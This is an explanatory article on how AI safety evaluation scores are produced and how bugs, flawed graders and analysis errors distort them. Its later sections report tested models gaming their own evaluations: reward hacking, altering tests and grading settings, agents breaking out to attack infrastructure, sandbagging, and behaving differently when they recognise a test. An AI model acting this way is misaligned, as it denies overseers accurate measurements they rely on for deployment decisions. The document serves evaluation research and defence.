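# Integrity and provenance of AI safety evaluation results

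## What is a safety evaluation result, and how does it reach a deployment decision?

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies or weaknesses in its protections. Developers run these tests before they release a powerful model, as do outside bodies such as government institutes and non-profits. The scores help the developer decide whether to release the model and with which restrictions.

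An evaluation result is a score or finding about a model, together with the conditions under which testers obtained it: the model version, tasks, tools, and number of tries. A score of 22% alone is not a result by this definition, because a reader cannot tell how the model would have done with better tools or more time. Safety claims can depend on these scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a Claude model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

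Different tests support different claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes capability tests, which check whether a model can do something at all when testers try hard to bring it out; safeguard tests, which check whether the filters and monitors around the model withstand attack; and comparisons between models under equal conditions. It leaves out propensity tests, which examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice, whereas Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" mainly for those. In the broad sense, the term covers all of these tests.

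### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model and wants to know how well it can break into computers. The developer's testers have 200 hacking tasks. Under the developer's own rule, a model that solves at least 20% of them (40 tasks) may be released only with extra safeguards.

The model's true success rate is 22%, the share of tasks it would solve given an endless supply of the same kind, with the same tools and budget. Nobody in the story knows this number, and the test is meant to estimate it. The right decision is to add the safeguards. In a sound test, the model will solve 44 tasks on average.

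### From snapshot to graded attempts

Testing begins with a snapshot, one fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and settings. Developers keep adjusting the model and its safeguards before and after release, so customers may get a different version from the one tested. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration. Statistics can sometimes reveal that a model has changed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 192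 language models performed on the individual questions of eight safety benchmarks, and showed that the method can detect when a company has changed the model behind a public interface.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a hidden item, the flag, in a target computer system. The 200 invented tasks are of this kind. AISI tunes its set-up on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would overstate the model's ability. It also asks developers for a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task.

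The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and budget and runs it through each task. Its quality can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier material so that the model retained what mattered. When AISI raised the budget in one set of exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the upper limit. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. A capability score from weak elicitation is only a lower bound, and OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure.

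The model then attempts each task, once in the invented example. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes six independent runs per task, about 1,000 in all. In theory these take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart the runs.

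A grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. Simple code can grade a search for a flag, because the model either found it or did not. For open-ended answers, AISI gives a language model a marking scheme that domain experts wrote, and calibrates its marks against scores from human experts. Each attempt also leaves a transcript, a step-by-step record of the model's outputs and actions. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the test's designer did not intend. Human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score.

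### From attempts to a number

The share of solved tasks carries sampling error, because another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different share. For a success rate p and n independent tasks, the standard error, or typical size of this deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.22 and n = 200, that is √(0.1716/200) ≈ 0.029, or about 3 percentage points. Roughly two tests in three would put the model between 19% and 25%, a range that includes the threshold. Even if the evaluators are honest and their code has no errors, there is about a 22% chance that the model solves fewer than 40 tasks and gets a score that allows its release without the safeguards it needs.

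Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, and with 800 tasks it would still be about 1.5 points. Repeating the same tasks helps only to a limited extent. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt. Testers who repeat those tasks learn almost nothing about the tasks they did not pick.

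Random variation can also hide other faults. A bug that removed six of the model's 44 successes would lower its score from 22% to 19%, across the threshold, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether the cause was a bug or bad luck.

METR condenses its results into a different number, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works or can work alone.

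METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve for the probability of success against human task time and finding where it crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric and put leading models of the time at around 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. The time horizon also applies mostly to software work, and METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. Human review can also change the estimate substantially. GPT-5.4's fell from roughly 13 hours at first pass to about 6 once METR counted only successes without reward hacking.

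### From report to decision

The testers write up their findings in a report. OpenAI recommends that it state the claim under test, the model, tools, harness and safeguards, the budget, and how the testers looked for distortions. The developer then uses the findings in a wider argument. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls a specific, testable assertion about a model's safety a "safety claim". A "safety case" combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it states the assumptions and the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured similarly. Its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, uses eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.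 If an evaluation supporting that claim is wrong, part of the argument fails.

A developer's safety framework determines what must follow from a finding. This policy ties levels of capability to levels of protection, and laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish one. Under the if-then rule in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still maps thresholds to protections. But Anthropic writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and its recommendations ask developers for a strong argument instead. AISI's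 stated goal of defining beforehand which results count as above each threshold was closer to the old rule.

The invented 20% rule is strict. Outsiders can check the decision against the score, but near the threshold a difference of a point or two can change the decision. A decision based on an argument can withstand one doubtful score, though outsiders then have to trust more of the developer's judgement. A strict rule works better with a safety buffer, which the forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends in case the developer has under-elicited the model. A buffer also protects against chance. With the threshold at 15%, the invented model would score below it in fewer than one test in a hundred.

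On August 18, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. After more evaluations, it concluded two weeks later in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards. The standard was changing during those weeks because OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

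Waiting until public release to make the decision may also be too late, because developers use models internally first. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some evaluators want third-party testing to happen during training.

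An error in a score can be more dangerous in one direction than in the other. If a weaker model with a true rate of 17% scores 21%, the developer loses time and money adding safeguards it did not need. If the 22% model scores 18%, it is released without protection. The dangerous error is therefore a score that is too low in a capability test, but one that is too high in a safeguard test, because the developer will rely on protections that fail. A safeguard score can be too high when testers try only simple prompts but real attackers would build their own harness. Reward hacking usually raises a capability score, which errs towards caution. Correcting for it lowers the score, so a reviewer who disallows too many successes errs on the dangerous side.

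### Integrity, provenance and validity

A result has integrity if it is what the stated procedure produced, with nothing altered, lost or left out in a way that misleads. It has provenance if there is a checkable record of which model, code, data, settings and people produced it. It has validity if it measures what the testers say it measures.

Suppose the model solves 60 tasks in the invented test, and the testers kept full records and changed nothing. Someone then discovers that the solutions to half the tasks were in the training data, which is called contamination. The result has integrity and provenance but lacks validity, because it reflects memory as well as hacking skill. Now suppose the tasks are fresh and well made, but a crash wiped out 20 attempts and the software counted them as failures. The test is valid, but the score lacks integrity. If nobody recorded which snapshot the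 testers used, the result lacks provenance, and no outsider could confirm the score even though it may be right.

A well-documented evaluation result can still be open to interpretation. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading evaluations like any scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, but people can still dispute what its time horizon measures and which claims it supports. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

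### Who or what can corrupt a result

An outside attacker might break into the systems that hold the model, the tasks or the scores, while an insider, such as an employee with a stake in the launch date, already has access. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including both people and AI systems.

The developer as an organisation has a commercial motive, because safeguards cost money. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. The developer also largely controls what others see. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside evaluators can reduce this reliance, especially if they are embedded with employee-like access,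 which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced for a METR team.

The tested model may interfere too, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's policy also warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence people use to judge the systems' safety.

Evaluation results can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical method that had affected its time horizon estimates. In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. If testers don't know that a model has internet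 access, their report will misdescribe the test it took.

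## How do ordinary bugs in evaluation code change the score?

Like other software, evaluation code can contain honest mistakes at any stage, from the harness, tasks and grader to the statistical analysis and figures. Where a mistake occurs largely determines whether it raises or lowers the score.

### The harness

An attempt at a hacking task can take hundreds of steps, and the model succeeds only if its tools, its record of earlier steps and its connection to the target all keep working. A fault in any of them can turn a success into a failure, but the reverse hardly ever happens. Harness bugs therefore mostly lower capability scores, which is dangerous because the model looks less capable than it is.

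Suppose the time limit in the invented 200-task test is too short, so the harness cuts off one in ten attempts that would have succeeded. The expected score falls from 22% to 0.9 × 22% = 19.8%, or 39.6 tasks, just under the threshold of 40. The chance that the model scores below the threshold rises from about 22% to about 50%. Adding tasks doesn't fix this, because a larger sample only estimates the lowered score more precisely. With 800 tasks, the sound test would wrongly clear the model about 8% of the time, and the faulty one about 54% of the time.

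Some harness faults are less predictable. WebArena is a benchmark (a shared set of test tasks) in which agents work on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent tested on WebArena, notes that changes one run makes to a site can affect the next. An earlier run might have already completed the task or made it impossible.

The provider running the model can also distort the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its *Best Practice* guide that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with compressed weights or a wrongly configured prompt format. Average scores rarely reveal this, so the Network recommends a small trial run to check whether results roughly match the model's published scores.

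A setting that testers chose can mislead as badly as a bug if they leave it out of the report. For example, AISI got a gain of up to 59% from a tenfold increase in the token budget, and readers could not have seen this if the budget had gone unreported. If that were a relative gain and it applied to the invented model, a score of 22% at the larger budget would be about 14% at the smaller one. That drop is much larger than the one the timeouts cause, although both tests work correctly. OpenAI suggests that reports give the expected cost of each successful solve as well as the budget, since a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

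Testers can also report a setting wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's test results, at first gave the budget for one evaluation as "a 1M token limit". Six days after publication, Anthropic changed this to "an unlimited token budget". The correction affects what readers can conclude, because a score under a tight limit is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

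### Tasks and graders

If a missing file makes a task impossible, counting that task as a failure lowers the score. When *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena, 23 of the 812 tasks would not run because a collection of Wikipedia pages could not be downloaded. The paper reported results on the other 789. If it had counted the 23 as failures, a perfect agent would have scored 97.2%. Wrong reference answers usually lower the score too, because the grader rejects correct work. The *Surfer 2* team checked the original WebArena by hand and corrected 71 tasks, some with typos and others with contradictions that made the result meaningless.

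Graders both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, sometimes within one benchmark. WebArena has 45 tasks whose answer must match the reference exactly, so a correct answer can fail over a trivial difference in wording. It also has 176 tasks that accept any answer containing the required text, so a response can pass even if it includes wrong answers alongside the right one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which rule-based graders for web tasks often rejected correct work.

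Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest audit, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They studied 17 benchmarks for AI agents, most of them in use at leading AI companies, and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The first part covers whether a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. The second covers whether the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded, and the third covers what the benchmark's makers disclose. When they applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, they found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven, and inadequate reporting in all ten. They also measured the size of several errors, including some in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark they examined separately.

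| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are impossible by design | 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looks for a trace of one kind of attack, whether or not the attack worked | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests try too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
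| WebArena (use of websites) | Loose text matching and an AI grader that nobody had validated | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can reach the tests that grade it | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| OSWorld (computer use, Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after release, so the grader looks in the wrong place | 28 points too low |

These errors are not all of the same kind. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from re-examining what real agents had done. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could gain without doing any of the work, and an agent that attempts the tasks in earnest would gain less, perhaps nothing. (Whether models take such shortcuts is a matter for the next section.)

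The τ-bench flaw is the most instructive for safety testing. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent outscored one built on GPT-4o. The same thing can happen in any test that counts the absence of a bad outcome as success. If the harness crashes during a test of whether a model will help with an attack, the transcript contains no help, and a careless grader will count the run as a refusal. Harness bugs that make a model look less capable would make it look safer in this kind of test.

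Several benchmarks have since been repaired. The code repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* lists a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench and another that addresses the 13 broken tasks among OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks. CVE-Bench's maintainers released a corrected version, described in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena-Verified has audited tasks and reference answers, and its graders always give the same verdict on the same work. Developers of some newer benchmarks assess them against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own tasks and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

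Repairing a benchmark also makes old and new scores hard to compare, so a report has to name the version it used. After publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified".

### METR's regularisation mistake

Even when every attempt runs properly and the grader marks it correctly, an error in the analysis can distort the result. METR fixed an error of this kind in its time horizon estimates on 3 March 2026.

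METR models the probability p that an AI agent succeeds at a task that takes a human t hours as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. For each model, METR looks for the h and β that best explain the observed results, which means maximising the log-likelihood

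L = Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over the tasks, S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, and the weight w reduces the influence of large families of similar tasks.

The code instead maximised C·L − β², with C set to 10. Statisticians call the extra term regularisation, and often add it deliberately to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. Here it pulled the slope towards zero, and METR found no good reason for doing that.

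The β² term flattened the curve because it stopped the fit before L reached its maximum. The maximum of C·L − β² occurs where dL/dβ equals 2β/C rather than zero. Since 2β/C is positive, a steeper curve would have fitted the data better. METR addressed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes 2β/C negligible.

The effect of a flatter curve on the time horizon h depends on where the data lie. In the model, h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the success rate on tasks of length t and β is the slope. Suppose a strong model's results firmly establish one point on the curve, an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its time horizon is 3 × 4 = 12 hours. If the penalty lowers the slope to 0.86, the curve reaches 50% at about 15 hours instead. Correcting the slope then cuts the estimate by 20%.

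The effect is reversed for a weak model. If it succeeds on 20% of eight-minute tasks, its horizon is 2 minutes with a slope of 1 and 1.6 minutes with a slope of 0.86. A model of middling ability has results on both sides of its 50% point, so that point stays roughly the same when the slope changes.

Recent models had time horizons near the upper end of METR's tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours, so few results beyond those horizons constrained their curves. The fix lowered these models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts an 80% success rate, had generally been too low, and the fix changed it more for earlier models.

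An error of 20% is small compared with the stated uncertainty, which often spans a factor of two in each direction. Legitimate choices can have larger effects. METR tried other reasonable curves, and some lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. When it left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. But METR can explain such choices so that readers can allow for them, which is impossible with a term nobody knows is there. The term also lowered weak models' horizons and raised strong models', which made progress between them look faster than it was.

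A timeout bug that makes a strong model fail a few easy tasks could raise its estimated time horizon, even though it would lower the model's success rate. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks.

### Mislabelled figures

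A correct number can mislead if the figure showing it is mislabeled. In April 2026, readers noticed two apparent cases in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally.

The first figure covers questions about things that don't exist, such as invented theories. Anthropic asked each model directly whether the thing was real, and then asked a question that assumed it was. A model counted as dishonest if it said the thing wasn't real but then answered the second question as if it were. The caption reads "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0%. But the text beside the figure describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back.

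The other figure covers requests that a model cannot fulfil because a tool or some context is missing. Its caption reads "Hallucination rate", and Mythos Preview again has the highest bars, at 84.8% and 93.8%. According to the text, however, Mythos Preview has the lowest hallucination rate in both settings.

The captions are almost certainly wrong and the text right. Anthropic says it picked the prompts for the second figure from cases where Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so that model should have a high hallucination rate. Yet its bar for missing tools is only 26.0%, which makes sense if the bars show how often a model did not hallucinate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, reads both figures this way. The error made the model look much worse than it was, but on a chart of jailbreak success the same error would make weak safeguards look strong.

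Anthropic revised the card on April 8, a day after publication. It corrected two model names, a misattributed quotation and several other details, but left both captions unchanged. jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki, records another round of corrections on April 14 without listing them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the captions. Press coverage of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, took figures of this kind to mean that Anthropic's models hallucinate around 90% of the time.

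### How testers catch errors

Code review by a second person is the most general defence. A program with a leftover penalty term still runs without errors and draws a plausible curve, so the reviewer has to compare the code with the formula it is supposed to implement. Review should also cover the finished report. One reader asked Opus 4.6 to find problems in the Mythos Preview card's plots, and it flagged the "Dishonesty rate" figure first.

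In a known-answer test, testers give the system a case whose correct result they already know. For tasks, the checklist recommends an oracle solver, a program that submits the correct solution to every task. If it scores below 100%, either a task or the grader is broken. For the statistics, testers can simulate results from a model with a chosen time horizon and slope and check whether the analysis recovers them. In this test, METR's old code would have returned slopes that were too shallow.

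An agent that does nothing can expose scoring bugs, because it should score zero on a capability test. Its 38% on τ-bench would have revealed a problem at once. Unexpected patterns in real agents' results can also reveal bugs. While repairing CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents in trial runs always passed for one type of attack. The cause was a shortcut in the test environment, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

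These checks could all miss the timeout bug in the invented example. The do-nothing agent would still score zero, and an oracle solver that submits its stored answers in seconds would never reach the time limit. Someone has to look at the failed runs. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failures and strange outputs, and to try small runs before a full one. But the bug turns only about four successes into failures, among some 160 failures, so a reviewer who reads 20 failed transcripts at random has a little over a 40% chance of seeing one of them. An automated search for every run that ended at the time limit would find them all. For faults that are harder to define, the Network suggests using language models to scan the transcripts and checking a sample of their verdicts against human judgement.

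Some errors will still get through, so it matters whether testers publish corrections. Anthropic lists changes at the front of its system cards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, it replaced a figure that had shown scores from the wrong set of test questions. METR went further with its regularisation mistake and published the old and new estimates for every model side by side, so anyone who had relied on an old number could see how far off it was. If a developer has already released a model based on a wrong score, it has to correct the report and also check whether the release decision still holds.

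## Can the tested model corrupt its own result?

A flawed grader can accidentally mark a wrong answer as right. If the tested model is an agent that can read files, run programs and search a network, it may find the flaw and exploit it to raise its score, which is called reward hacking. It may also deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging and lowers the score. In both cases, the score no longer reflects the ability that the testers wanted to measure.

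### Why an agent can reach its grader

To grade a programming task, testers usually have to run the agent's code, which can also report false results or change the tests around it. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, compared the frameworks that testers commonly use and found that most share a weakness. Their scoring code, even if sound, takes its measurements in an environment that the agent's work controls.

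A tested model can corrupt its own result in several known ways. It may get hold of the expected answers or the hidden tests, as when METR saw a model retrieve an answer that the scorer had already computed. It may alter the checks by changing the tests or the tools the tests depend on, or by making a failed test report success. What it leaves behind after one test can interfere with the next if both run in the same environment. It can also submit output that disrupts the program reading it, or use its network access for things the task doesn't require, such as looking up a published solution.

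If an agent alters a check, the score loses its integrity because the stated procedure did not produce it. If the agent looks up the answer with a tool the testers gave it, the procedure may have run exactly as stated, but the score lacks validity.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an AI agent that audits benchmarks for such weaknesses. It maps the places where the grader handles anything a tested model can influence, searches them for eight classes of flaw, and builds a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested model. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task.

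Those scores show what an agent can do when it sets out to break a benchmark and has its code, but not how much the published scores of ordinary models are inflated. Some published scores are inflated, though. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' saved history. If it had failed all of those tasks instead, it would have scored about 61%.

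### How often models cheat

The best evidence on ordinary behaviour in safety tests is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026. AISI gave five models its hacking tasks, each with a defined scope and rules, and did not prompt them to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if the model went outside the scope or broke the rules as a shortcut to the goal. A separate language model flagged these actions in the transcripts. Staff had refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

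All five models attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 independent runs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of training matter more. The rates include failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish, and to their knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any of those results.

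When AISI asked the models what they had done, they did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. This is a narrower claim than Constantin's report that most of the models would not admit to wrongdoing. Some models acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Testers can't rely on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while it works) either. Models often cheated without discussing it there, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

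In one of AISI's cases, staff had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for another way and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. An impossible task therefore lowers the score and also gives a persistent agent a reason to attack the test itself.

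The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search its old transcripts. It found that models had cheated successfully, including in some hacking tests where they used the internet to find walkthroughs and answers.

The most serious known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in an internal hacking evaluation got past network controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on a message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on July 19 five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research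 computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Changed settings make a score worthless unless someone can establish which runs they affected. Less obviously, the message board undermines the usual formula for the standard error, which assumes independent attempts, because it lets agents share notes. A thousand such runs may hold far less information than a thousand independent ones, even if no agent tampered with the grader.

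An agent can also spoil a measurement without breaking any rule. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that a test has protocol validity if success still requires the ability it is meant to measure. In one task, the agent had to construct an optimal sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted the best solution, which is public, and got full marks with no sign of having searched for one itself.

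Shao and colleagues require three links before they call a score misleading: the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but makes no use of it has not inflated its score. Where a comparison exists, they measure the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. They had a language model judge 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, and checked its findings against the saved transcripts, submissions and grading records. They found exposures and reward hacking in 67.0% of the transcripts from one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. In the paired comparisons, G ran from 0.45 to 1.00, so in the worst case the shortcut accounted for the entire score. These are rates for two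 of the 15 benchmarks, and the comparisons cover only cases where a score without the shortcut was available, so neither figure is an average for agent benchmarks in general.

### What to do with a score that includes cheating

Testers who find cheating still have to decide how to count it. Discounting GPT-5.4's reward-hacked successes cut its time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI concludes that reports should show which successes reviewers disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

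With GPT-5.6 Sol, the judgement mattered so much that no usable estimate was left. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
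| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the cheating made an outside evaluator more dependent on the developer's own numbers.

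The standard method can underestimate a model's hacking ability, even though it looks strict. Suppose the invented model solves 34 of its 200 hacking tasks properly and gets the flag by a shortcut in another 20, 10 of which it could have solved without the shortcut. Its true rate is then 44 of 200, or 22%. Counting the shortcuts as successes gives 54, or 27%. Counting them as failures gives 34, or 17%, and leaving them out gives 34 of 180, or about 19%. The last two scores are below the 20% threshold, so the developer would release the model without the safeguards it needs.

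When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating, and no scoring rule can recover that information. If there is time, it is better to close the shortcut and run those 20 tasks again. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might prevent some of this data loss.

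In a hacking evaluation, cheating can be evidence of hacking ability. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has failed the assigned task, but it has also shown that it can hack something. A report that records only a zero for that run omits what may be the run's most important finding.

### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

A model could lower its score enough to change the result by deliberately failing a few tasks. The hypothetical model solves 44 tasks on average. If it deliberately failed five of those, it would miss the threshold, and testers could not tell this from bad luck.

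CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, reports that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when testers prompted them to, but that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it learn that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. Its performance did not drop. It scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

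The high scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in this test. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat, because it may have recognized that the story was fake in about half the samples. The rate was 0% in the comparison samples, which suggests that the sandbagging set-up itself aroused the suspicion. In the other 48% of the sandbagging samples, the model showed at most weak signs of suspicion and still performed almost perfectly. The result is therefore still some evidence of how the model would act if it believed the threat, unless it was suspicious without writing it down.

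Awareness of being tested damages some kinds of evaluation more than others. A model that recognizes a hacking test and still tries its best will produce a valid capability score. The score falls only if the model also has a reason to underperform. A propensity test is more fragile because a model may act differently when it recognizes that it is being watched.

There is some evidence that it can. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the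 effect holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold.

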